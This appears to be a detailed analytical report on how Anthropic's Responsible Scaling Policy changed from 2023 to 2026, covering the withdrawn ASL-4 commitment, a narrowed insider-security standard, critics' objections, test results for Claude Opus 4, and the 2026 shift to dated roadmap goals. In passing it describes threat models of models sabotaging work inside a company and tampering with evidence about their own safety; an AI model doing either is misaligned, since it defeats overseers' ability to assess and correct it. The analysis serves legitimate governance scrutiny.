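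The timing may be innocent. Staff notice the flaws in a rule when they have to apply it, so a company will often revise its rules for a tier as it approaches that tier. Anthropic said it made the change because thresholds don't come in levels, and the same update included the CBRN-4 threshold, which was part of the work it had promised. But Anthropic had already separated thresholds from safeguards in October 2024. If that was the reason, it could have withdrawn the promise then, seven months before Opus 4.

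### The accusation and its corrections

The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely made the accusation on the day of the release, in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published in his newsletter, Obsolete. He quoted the 2023 promise and reported that the policy then in force didn't publicly define ASL-4.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a "precautionary and provisional action". It had not established that the model needed them, but it couldn't clearly rule out the risks. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, had told TIME that in internal tests the model was better than earlier ones at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Under the policy, Anthropic treats a model it can't clear as if it had crossed the threshold, so Lovely had good grounds for saying the company had reached ASL-3.

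A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. But if the promise had ended in October, Anthropic had no need to withdraw it in March, in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025). Under the spokesperson's account, the promise would have ended seven months before the release instead of 52 days, but Anthropic would have ended it without mentioning it in the October changelog.

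After publication, Anthropic told Lovely that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. He added this to the article and clarified that a redline, a document marking changes between versions, discussed the change to the original commitment. He kept the headline and still argued that Anthropic had not fully met its commitment, because it had promised warning-sign evaluations as well as thresholds, and Obsolete found only high-level thresholds in the policy.

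Mikhail Samin had meanwhile repeated the original charge on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that Anthropic had reached ASL-3 without defining ASL-4 and had changed its policy so that it no longer had to, while telling almost nobody. He concluded that nobody could trust the company's commitments when they conflicted with its commercial interests, and that people should not work there on making models more capable.

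An Anthropic employee replied that this was false. The policy specified the ASL-4 thresholds, which the employee identified as CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and the company had tested Opus 4 against both before releasing it. Samin apologized and retracted his post. He said he had only glanced at the policy's table of contents and trusted Obsolete's reporting, and that he remembered the original commitment as being about thresholds rather than safeguards.

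Samin probably retracted more than he needed to. He was wrong that Anthropic had left ASL-4 entirely undefined, but right that it had dropped the commitment. Lovely pointed out in the same discussion that Samin's memory of the promise was also incomplete, quoting the passages on warning-sign evaluations.

The employee's answer was also flawed, because AI R&D-4 calls for ASL-3 security. Other participants noticed this, and the employee agreed that the terminology was confusing. One participant asked where the policy defined the ASL-4 safeguards, since a threshold is of little use if nobody knows which safeguards it requires. Anthropic had put off defining them for CBRN-4 until a future update.

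### The security change eight days before the release

Anthropic had amended the policy again on May 14, eight days before it released Opus 4, this time narrowing a safeguard it was about to apply.

The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be highly protected against most attempts to steal a model's weights, including attempts by its own employees. A footnote limits which employees this covers. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to control "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promises to control only "basic insider risk", which comes from employees without access to the systems that process the weights. The standard no longer covers anyone who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access, because they now count as sophisticated insiders.

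Anthropic had also said in the old footnote that it would strengthen its insider protections as part of its "ASL-4 preparations", but in the new one it referred only to preparations for "higher security levels".

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that theft of model weights was not the main danger at the CBRN-3 or AI R&D-4 thresholds. At CBRN-3, the danger is that many novices get help with weapons, which the company thought more likely through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's protections, than through theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. At AI R&D-4, the danger is mostly that a model sabotages work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

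Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected on LessWrong the day after the release that Anthropic hadn't explained what counted as a system that processes model weights, or how many employees could get access to one. He guessed that a large share of the technical staff might be able to. If so, he doubted that the company could be highly protected against organized criminals, because hackers commonly break into an employee's account and use that person's access.

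Greenblatt didn't accept the reasons either. Other groups might steal a valuable model for commercial purposes and let it spread, so theft could still put it in the hands of many novices. A model able to replace a junior researcher could also speed up AI development for a less careful company or a hostile government. Greenblatt noted that ASL-3 security had to be good enough for every model below Anthropic's ASL-4 threshold, which was very high for AI research.

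Anthropic's reason for AI R&D-4 is also hard to reconcile with its own policy. The only security measure the policy required at that threshold was the ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to prevent theft. If theft hardly matters there, the requirement has little point, and if theft does matter, then so does the risk from the employees best placed to commit it. The reason for CBRN-3 is better, since a single stolen copy does much less harm than a public jailbreak unless the thief passes it on.

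Greenblatt's most serious suspicion was that Anthropic might have been out of compliance with its policy until the amendment took effect. The policy required ASL-3 security, or interim measures of equal strength, once Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. If its security already met the old standard, he saw no obvious reason to lower the standard days before the release. He also listed innocent explanations: Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or a late security review might have found a gap that the company compensated for until it changed the policy. He had no evidence that would settle the question, and his main complaint was that outsiders had no way to find out.

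He thought the immediate danger from Opus 4 was limited and that other companies had weaker security commitments. Lovely called the security change a more significant retreat than the one he had reported. I think Lovely is right about the immediate effects, because the May change weakened a rule for a model that customers would be using the following week, while in March Anthropic had released itself from having to write rules for future models.

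### How openly Anthropic disclosed the changes

Lovely, Samin and Greenblatt all said Anthropic acted quietly. Whether that is fair depends on which change they meant and where a reader would have looked for it.

| Change | Changelog in the policy | Summary on the website |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: the 2023 wording of the ASL-4 promise leaves the policy | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| March 2025: Anthropic drops the commitment | Stated, with a reason | Only the new commitment mentioned |
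| May 2025: Anthropic excludes more insiders from the security standard | Stated, with reasons | Stated, as "a minor revision" |

The policy document supports Anthropic on the March change. The changelog has a plainly worded sentence withdrawing the commitment. Anthropic's earlier copy of version 2.1 contains the same sentence, so the company did not add it in response to the criticism in May. Anthropic had already removed the 2023 wording from the policy in October, so if it had wanted to hide the withdrawal, it could have said nothing further and few people would have noticed.

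Anthropic's website introduced version 2.1 as "minor updates" that clarified which thresholds needed stronger safeguards. The summary there ended with the new commitment to reconsider the thresholds at each upgrade but left out the promise that this replaced. Someone who read only the website would have thought that Anthropic had taken on an extra duty. The withdrawal of the earlier promise appeared only on the last page of the policy, where it followed the new commitment under the heading "Iterative Commitment".

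Obsolete's article appeared 52 days after the change, and Samin asked at the time whether anyone outside the company had known. This suggests that the people most likely to care hadn't learned of the change from the changelog, though it doesn't prove concealment.

"Quietly" is therefore a fair description of the October omission and the March summary, but not of the changelog. It fits the May change least well, because Anthropic said on its website exactly which insiders it had excluded. Greenblatt's main objection to that change was to the word "minor", and he credited the company for publishing and explaining its changes.

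The October omission is harder to defend. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to note any updates in the policy before putting them into effect. When it rewrote the policy a year later, it described only what it considered "the most notable changes" and did not mention that its best-known deadline was gone.

### Whether a company can bind itself

Lovely also worried that commitments aren't worth much if a company can change them, a problem that would remain even if Anthropic had announced every change prominently. He asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. When a LessWrong reader suggested that the 2023 policy might have been only the company's best plan at the time, Lovely answered that Anthropic had used the word "commit". He considered the change itself small compared with what other AI companies had done.

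A company that considers only its own interests will keep a promise if the staff time and delayed releases would hurt it less than the effort and lost reputation of amending the promise. A deadline for defining the next tier of safeguards is therefore least reliable when a valuable model is waiting for release, because keeping the promise then hurts the company most. Publicity increases the damage from amending a deadline, so a company loses less by making a change that few people notice.

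Anthropic had promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer who checked the company against the policy in force after March 31 would find no missed deadline, because the amended policy no longer contained one. Neither would an employee who wanted to report a violation.

Anthropic's spokesperson disputed the idea that the company could update the policy at any time, and pointed to the procedure for amending it. In version 2.2, Anthropic set out the steps:

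1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change.
2. The board of directors approves it, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
3. Anthropic updates the public version of the policy before the change takes effect and records the differences in a changelog.

These steps do make the policy harder to amend. An executive who wants to change a rule to release a model has to persuade the directors, consult the Trust, and publish the new text, which critics can compare with the old one. Without the published versions, Lovely and Greenblatt could hardly have made their case.

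But Anthropic makes every decision in the procedure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and they also decide whether a model has come too close to a threshold and how to interpret ambiguous passages. The Trust has only a right to be consulted, so Lovely overstated its role in writing of changes that need its approval. The policy sets no minimum notice period, so Anthropic can publish an amendment the day before it takes effect.

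The Trust could have more influence through the board. Obsolete cited a 2024 TIME report that the Trust would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by that November. A board majority chosen by the Trust might well refuse to drop a safety deadline just before a release. But in May 2025, Anthropic's website listed only four directors, and the company hadn't answered Lovely's question about this when he published. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This helps with checking how the company assesses its models, but it doesn't let the Trust veto changes to the policy.

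In the 2023 version, Anthropic also wrote that most updates would be incremental, such as adding a new level or slightly modifying its tests, and that it would substantially loosen the policy only in extreme emergencies. Withdrawing the duty to define the next level is hard to describe as incremental. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that the company went further in February 2026 and dropped its core commitment to pause development when safeguards weren't ready.

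A promise that a company can amend still has some value. One participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's post largely agreed that the policy was toothless, and expected Anthropic's leaders to do what they thought best by interpreting the rules, editing them or openly loosening them. But the commenter also thought that written security requirements create expectations even if the company meets them late, and that a policy can help executives resist investors who want them to spend less on safety. A deadline can have similar effects, provided that people notice when the company removes it.

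Anthropic had already promised that if it lowered its safeguards because of a competitor, as its policy allowed, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. For any other weakening of the policy, including withdrawing a deadline, it had promised only a changelog entry.

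## Whether the ASL-4 deadline was met, clause by clause

By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, it had withdrawn its promise to define ASL-4. If the company did the promised work anyway, the withdrawal did the public little harm. The evidence of whether it did is in what Anthropic published around the release: version 2.2 of its policy, an announcement and a longer report about the ASL-3 protections, and the system card, a document of test results released with a new model.

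| Clause of the 2023 promise | What Anthropic had on May 22, 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Define ASL-4 capabilities | Thresholds for weapons (CBRN-4) and AI research (AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5), but none for cyberattacks or for self-replication in the real world | Mostly met |
| Define warning-sign evaluations for ASL-4 | Biology tests for CBRN-4 and research tests for AI R&D-4, outside the policy and in several cases without a pass mark | Partly met |
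| Write the ASL-4 safeguards (promised in the 2023 announcement) | An outline of the argument required at AI R&D-4, but no ASL-4 standard | Not met |
| Do this before training continues past the ASL-3 trigger | Thresholds and tests in place before release, but no public record of when the trigger came | Met by release, unproven for training |
| Define ASL-5 evaluations before training ASL-4 models | A threshold for AI R&D-5, without tests of its own | Not yet due |

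### Whether Anthropic had reached ASL-3

The ASL-4 clauses came due only when Anthropic reached ASL-3, and the company applied the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 without concluding that the model needed them. The relevant threshold, CBRN-3, concerns helping novices with weapons. In version 2.2, Anthropic measured this help against what novices could achieve with funding, up to a year and the online resources available in 2023.

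The test results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) were mixed. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 kept the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, and every participant still made critical errors, but Anthropic thought the result was too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3. The model scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.8 that counted as evidence for ASL-3, and 0.72 on another, in the range that called for more testing. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below the 27 that would have caused concern.

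According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7 to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model, even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have the measures ready before it needed them and to start improving them early. Anthropic's announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, added that the company's policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure a model needed, and that it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

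By the release, however, the upgrade was no longer a choice, because the policy required it for any model that Anthropic couldn't clear.

Anthropic had therefore reached ASL-3 in the sense used in the 2023 footnote, where the term refers to a set of safeguards. When it released Opus 4, Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model had ASL-3 abilities.

The ASL-3 evaluations were meant to trigger before a model reached the threshold, so under the stricter wording of the promise, doubt about whether Opus 4 had crossed it doesn't postpone the deadline. The company could have argued that its tests were too cautious, as version 1.0 allowed, but it took the results seriously enough to keep the protections, so the better view is that the deadline had arrived.

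### The definition of ASL-4 capabilities

Version 2.2 kept the three thresholds above CBRN-3: help for state weapons programs (CBRN-4), automation of a junior researcher's work (AI R&D-4) and dramatic acceleration of AI progress (AI R&D-5).

CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 define ASL-4 in the sense of the 2023 policy, because they required ASL-4 safeguards. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, but in the system card Anthropic labeled it "ASL-4 autonomy" and labeled AI R&D-5 "ASL-5 autonomy". Going by those labels, the AI research threshold that was due would be AI R&D-4 instead of AI R&D-5.

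The 2025 thresholds cover only some of the dangers listed in Anthropic's 2023 guess at ASL-4. They cover help to a malicious AI program, but weapons are the only national security risk they include.

The capability thresholds in version 2.2 leave out cyberattacks, the 2023 policy's main illustration of ASL-4. That policy described a world where security professionals who talk about cybersecurity mostly mean attacks carried out with AI. In version 2.2, Anthropic was still only investigating such attacks, and it left open whether stronger safeguards would be needed at all, since the same skills can help defenders. It promised tests before or after release, but no result would automatically have required stronger protection.

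Real-world replication, another danger on the 2023 list, also has no threshold. Anthropic mentioned models that earn their own revenue and run copies of themselves in operations that are hard to shut down, but only as something that might follow the software checkpoint it set in October 2024.

These gaps don't prove that Anthropic broke its commitment, because it had written in 2023 that ASL-4 would involve "one or more" of the dangers on its list, and that the list would probably change. But they do mean that when the company ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections for Opus 4, it was ruling out only the dangers for which it had written thresholds.

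### The tests for the higher thresholds

Version 1.0 described how Anthropic would build tests for misuse. Anthropic would first work out who might cause a catastrophe and how, then decide which abilities would raise the risk too much, and finally look for measurable signs that a model had those abilities or would gain them with further scaling.

By May 2025 Anthropic had six sets of tests for the higher thresholds.

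| Test | Threshold | What would have counted as a warning | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about engineering harmless organisms in unusual ways | CBRN-4 | No fixed mark; a score similar to Sonnet 3.7's was weak reassurance | 0.45, against 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7 |
| Six computational biology tasks | CBRN-4 | Lower and upper bounds suggested by outside partners | Clearly below the bar on four |
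| Two days of probing by a biosecurity expert | CBRN-4 | No fixed mark; the expert's report | Unlikely to help experts to a substantially concerning degree |
| Six machine-learning engineering tasks | AI R&D-4 | Usually, matching an expert's solution | Matched on easier versions of three tasks |
| Scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects | AI R&D-4 | An average of 0.6 | 0.355 |
| Trials by a few technical staff | AI R&D-4 | Whether the model could replace a junior researcher | All said no |

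The research tests are the stronger evidence. The 0.6 mark is the only one that Anthropic described as pre-committed, and Opus 4 was far below it. Oddly, Sonnet 3.7, the older and generally weaker model, scored higher, at 0.440. Anthropic suspected that it had tuned the prompts mainly for Sonnet 3.7, so the score for Opus 4 may be too low, but the effect would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

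The biology tests left more room for judgment. SecureBio, which wrote the questions about engineering organisms, expected human experts to score about 10 percent, and the models had already passed that. Nobody knew which score would mean that a model could help invent a new weapon. Anthropic warned that a series of small gains could cross an important threshold unnoticed, and it declined to treat the result as strong evidence. About half of the outputs on one computational task were above the lower bound, as were a substantial number on another. Some high scores came from answers the models had found in the literature or remembered from training, rather than from the skill the tasks were meant to measure.

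Much of the case that Opus 4 had not reached the CBRN-4 threshold therefore rested on a comparison with Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already judged to be far from the threshold. The two models did about equally well on these tests. This comparison works for one generation of models if the earlier judgment was right. But small improvements can add up over several generations, so the company still needs a fixed point at which to stop.

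Anthropic also called its work on the threats behind CBRN-4 "still preliminary". Mapping those threats was supposed to be the first step, and the 2025 policy also required it before the company could rule out a threshold. The company shared some of its marks for weapons tests only with outside testers, so its preparations may have been better than the published record suggests.

AI R&D-5 had no tests of its own. Anthropic allowed itself to rule out both AI research thresholds by showing that a model hadn't reached the software checkpoint. Opus 4 passed one of the two checkpoint tests, a data-cleaning task, by succeeding on 33 percent of attempts when the pass mark was 20 percent. On the other, it solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 difficult programming problems and needed more than 21. Anthropic then relied on the tests for AI R&D-4. A model that can't do a junior researcher's job is unlikely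 to double the speed of AI progress, but it could, because a tool can speed up many researchers without replacing any of them.

None of these tests appeared in the policy, which had stopped specifying its tests in October 2024. But Anthropic set a low standard in 2023, when it considered ASL-3 already defined. Version 1.0 of the policy gave only five sample tasks for autonomy, which Anthropic called placeholders, and did not include the company's first work on tests for biological misuse. By that standard, the 2025 tests are a reasonable start on ASL-4 for biology and a good one for AI research.

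### The safeguards

By this point, Anthropic's ASL-3 standards contained seven criteria for deployment and four for security, and the company had introduced more than 100 new security controls to meet them. The policy had no corresponding section for ASL-4, and its glossary defined the ASL-2 and ASL-3 standards but not an ASL-4 standard.

| Threshold | Requirement in versions 2.1 and 2.2 | How much of it Anthropic had written |
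|---|---|---|
| CBRN-4 | ASL-4 deployment and security standards (expected) | Nothing beyond a plan to add more in a future update |
| AI R&D-4 | ASL-3 security standard and an affirmative case about misaligned goals | The standard in full and an outline of the affirmative case |
| AI R&D-5 | At least the ASL-4 security standard, and probably an affirmative case | One phrase, saying that the standard would protect against theft by states |

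Anthropic set these requirements in March 2025 and didn't change them in May. Obsolete originally reported that the policy didn't define ASL-4, which was correct for the safeguards.

The 2023 guess at ASL-4 was more specific than the binding policy of 2025. It included physical security of the kind intelligence agencies use, automatic monitoring of all use inside and outside the company, a procedure for shutting down in response to alarms, and external audits. One of its ideas, the affirmative case, became a requirement at AI R&D-4.

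In version 2.2, Anthropic also wrote that it believed the safeguards for its thresholds were achievable with enough investment and planning. It had no basis for believing this about the CBRN-4 safeguards, because it hadn't yet said what they were.

Anthropic could conclude that Opus 4 was below the thresholds that would call for an ASL-4 standard without having written one, but it needed the standard to prepare. It had been preparing its ASL-3 measures since at least September 2023 and put them into effect 20 months later. Even then, it expected its first version to be imperfect and described its limits on data leaving the secure systems as preliminary. Outside auditors had found important improvements while the security controls were still being designed, which they can't do for a standard that nobody has drafted. Anthropic had also said in 2023 that ASL-4 security would probably take several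 years of planning.

### Timing and the promise about ASL-5

Anthropic met the looser deadline, which was the model's release. It had published the CBRN-4 threshold and the current AI research thresholds 52 days earlier, and it tested for them before the release.

The stricter deadline fell during training, and the public record doesn't show whether Anthropic met it. The company tested snapshots of Opus 4 at various points, including versions without safety training, so it could have noticed when the model began to look dangerous. But Anthropic mostly reported results for the final model, so it's impossible to tell when an earlier version first passed an ASL-3 mark. The training data included public web pages as of March 2025, so training was still going on that month. The CBRN-4 threshold was ready in time if the first warning came in April, but late if it came in early March.

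It's also hard to say which result would have triggered the deadline. Version 1.0 was written for a fixed set of evaluations, whereas the later policy required Anthropic to weigh all the evidence together. The threshold on one of its ASL-3 tests, a set of virology questions with images, was the average score of human experts, and Sonnet 3.7 had already passed it. If a single test were enough, the deadline would have arrived with Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, before CBRN-4 existed, even though Anthropic had judged that model to be far enough below CBRN-3 overall.

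Some of the work on the higher thresholds clearly came before the release. Anthropic had tuned its research-project tests for Sonnet 3.7, so it was probably using them before it finished Opus 4. The AI research threshold had existed since October 2024.

The promise to define ASL-5 evaluations wasn't due, because Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4 was not an ASL-4 model. The company had still done part of the work by describing AI R&D-5, a level of danger above AI R&D-4, and attaching a number to it. But Anthropic said it had not yet worked out detailed safeguard commitments for that level, and it had no weapons threshold above CBRN-4. If the promise had survived and Anthropic had kept the labels in its system card, it would have had to define tests for AI R&D-5 before training a model that could do a junior researcher's job.

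### The result under three readings

On a narrow reading, Anthropic had to define only the thresholds, and it did so before the release. The definition is incomplete because it omits cyberattacks and replication, but it still has some value.

A middle reading also requires warning-sign evaluations. Anthropic had largely met this requirement for AI research, where most of its tests had warning thresholds, one of them set in advance. For weapons it had real tests, but it hadn't settled which threats they should represent or, in two of the three cases, what result would be a warning. On this reading Anthropic partly complied, though the dispute over dates during training remains open.

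On a broad reading that includes the safeguards, Anthropic didn't keep the promise, because it hadn't written the ASL-4 standard when it released a model under ASL-3.

Version 1.0 best supports the middle reading, because its specific clauses require Anthropic to define capabilities and evaluations but don't mention safeguards. The chart of the levels has columns for containment and deployment measures, which Anthropic filled in for ASL-2 and ASL-3 but not for ASL-4. The pause rule also supports this reading, because it covers a model that is close to a level Anthropic hasn't yet defined. That situation would hardly arise if the company had always written the safeguards a full tier ahead.

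The main evidence for the broad reading is still the September 2023 announcement. A reader who relied on it had no reason to search the policy for a narrower reading, and under the broad reading the company missed its deadline.

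## How Anthropic replaced higher tiers with dated goals in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that one of its thresholds was hard to apply. Two weeks later it rewrote its policy, stopped describing future safety levels and began to publish safety goals with target dates. Its reasons for the rewrite bear on a question that the dispute over ASL-4 had left open, which is whether a company can specify its next tier of safeguards in advance.

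### The difficulty with AI R&D-4

Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold applied to models that could do a junior researcher's job. On February 10, 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it. It added that ruling out the threshold with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Nine months earlier, for Opus 4, it could cite a score far below a cutoff it had set in advance.

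Crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required Anthropic to write an affirmative case about misaligned goals. The company started this work without conceding that it had crossed the threshold. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and on February 10 it published the external version of the report for Opus 4.6.

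This episode partly supports writing requirements early. Anthropic wrote the affirmative-case rule in March 2025, before any of its models was near the threshold, and eleven months later the rule was still specific enough to show what kind of document to produce. But the test for when the rule applied caused trouble, and Anthropic got around it by judging whether a new model clearly exceeds Opus 4.5, which is easier than judging whether the model could replace a junior colleague.

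Under the policy then in force, a model counted as over the threshold unless Anthropic could rule that out. The company maintained that it could still do so for Opus 4.6, though with less confidence than before. Outsiders couldn't tell how much more doubt would have changed that conclusion. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic justified the rewrite partly by saying that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

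### What version 3.0 did with ASL-4 and ASL-5

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, uses "ASL" only as a name for the protections on existing models. It drops the ASL-4 and ASL-5 standards, which Anthropic had never written in full, and the expectation that the company would complete them. In announcing the new version, Anthropic said it had intentionally left the later levels "largely undefined" and had hoped to develop them once it knew more.

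Anthropic replaced the higher tiers with a three-column table. It lists four capability thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do at each, and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic uses the industry-wide recommendations to guide its own planning and lobbying but doesn't commit to following them unilaterally.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
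|---|---|---|
| Significant help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Significant help with novel weapons for expert-backed teams | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise policymakers on the worst threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security around RAND's level 4 |
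| Opportunities for high-stakes sabotage by models that a company relies on heavily | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in regular Risk Reports | A strong argument that the models won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automation or dramatic acceleration of research by large, top-tier teams | Meet a set of goals from the Frontier Safety Roadmap and publish the results | Strong arguments about state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models' own goals |

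RAND, a research organization, has published a scale of security levels for model weights. Level 4 is meant to stop theft by state-level attackers, and level 5 to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable of them.

The recommendations in the right-hand column, which don't bind Anthropic, describe the next tier in more detail than the 2025 policy did. In version 2.2, Anthropic described the ASL-4 security standard only with a phrase about theft by states. In version 3.0, it specified which attackers a developer must be able to withstand and called for controls that would stop even the chief executive from getting around the company's rules on use. It also warned that the most capable models might tamper with the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic could therefore describe the next tier in advance, at least the attackers and what a developer must show, though it left out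 the specific controls and tests.

Anthropic removed AI R&D-4, along with its own commitment to write an affirmative case on reaching it. In the sabotage row, which covers a similar subject, the company promises to report on the risk and expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the recommended standard of argument.

### Anthropic's reasons

One of Anthropic's reasons was that, as it wrote in version 3.0, it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be needed. Its main example was biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available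 by the time such studies finished.

Anthropic also replaced the higher tiers because it thought their stricter safeguards might be impossible without help from others, whereas it had put the ASL-3 protections in place by itself at a reasonable cost. It cited RAND's judgment that level 5 security is "currently not possible" and will probably require assistance from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

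That remark identifies a weakness of next-tier deadlines. A company that must write its next rules, and knows it can't meet strict ones, will be tempted to write lenient ones. But saying that a standard is too hard to meet is different from saying that it is too early to write one. Anthropic could conclude that it couldn't meet RAND's level 5 standard only because RAND had already specified it in enough detail.

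Anthropic's wider argument was that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also hoped that governments would be ready to coordinate safeguards by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, but policymakers had instead turned toward competitiveness and economic growth. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it wouldn't have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

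The argument about competitors explains why a company would hesitate to promise a pause, but not why it would drop a deadline for writing its next standard. Drafting an ASL-4 standard takes some staff time but doesn't give competitors a lead. Anthropic could have kept a deadline for publishing the standard while making its implementation depend on what other companies did. Its new table comes close to that arrangement but has no deadline.

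### When Anthropic would still delay

Version 3.0 keeps two promises to delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold.

Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. That delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and it can't yet make a comparable one.

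The promises apply when a delay would do the company little harm or when every other developer is already being careful. Yet Anthropic justified the rewrite by describing a close race that includes one careless developer, which meets neither condition.

Anthropic makes a weaker promise about individual safeguards. If a competitor adopts a much better one that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

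### How GovAI's authors and other critics judged the change

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but they came to a more positive view after studying it. As they saw it, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and actually pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and then use the exception for reckless competitors, which would give it a reason to understate its own contribution to the risk. Or it could drop the commitment openly and add other measures. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

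They approved, but with several worries. They expected Anthropic to become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have attracted attention and might have prompted governments to act, whereas a report that admits a high risk and justifies the release anyway won't have the same effect. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and some might cite Anthropic's example to weaken theirs without adding anything in return. And since Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, it would be "grading its own homework". Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could at least have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals.

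Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in his newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He sympathized with a company that doesn't know where all its red lines should be, but he thought it a bad sign that Anthropic couldn't name any. In his view, its promise amounted to making a good argument, with the company deciding what counted as one. He saw the most value in the regular Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the points at which executives, the board or the Trust could veto a major step. He found the Roadmap mostly high-level, with some good details.

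Eight months later, Nathan Calvin, who had criticized Anthropic over a draft bill it shared with Congress, raised the same objection. One of his reasons for doubting the company was that version 3 gave up unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz recounts that Amodei replied at length, listing costly decisions he had made, including delaying the Mythos model and filtering biological content very aggressively.

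The two sides disagree mostly about how much the old promise would have constrained Anthropic. If Anthropic would never have paused, the rewrite did little more than remove a misleading impression, but more was lost if the embarrassment of breaking a written promise might have stopped even one release. Anthropic withdrew the promise before any model tested it, so the record can't settle the disagreement.

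### The Frontier Safety Roadmap goal by goal

Anthropic's deadlines now come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic (2026) describes the roadmap as a "forcing function", a way to make departments with other priorities cooperate on work that might otherwise slip. Its goals cover security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than hard commitments.

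Anthropic grades itself in a dated log of changes and keeps the original wording of old goals in an archive. For some goals, it recorded in advance how confident it was of meeting them, so readers can tell easy goals from difficult ones. It may change a goal as its understanding of the risks changes, but it has promised to try not to lower one simply because it can't meet it. The policy requires it to discuss changed and missed goals in its Risk Reports. It redacts parts of the public Roadmap to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers, but gives the full version to all full-time employees, the board and the Trust.

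| Goal | Target date | Status on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three experimental "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | Declared complete on April 2 |
| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | Finished on March 29 |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Declared complete on July 8 |
| Plan and cost a highly isolated research environment | May 15, later September 30, 2026 | Declared "broadly achieved" |
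| Build a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights | September 30, 2026 | Declared achieved |
| Check Claude's training and behavior against its constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired |
| Beat the bug bounty at finding jailbreaks | January 1, 2027 | Completed on October 6, 2026 |
| Propose a policy on embedded outside evaluators | December 15, 2026 | Open |
| Investigate attacks automatically | January 1, 2027 | Open |
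| Record and monitor all critical AI development | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Propose a policy on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | January 15, 2027 | Open |
| Complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Open |

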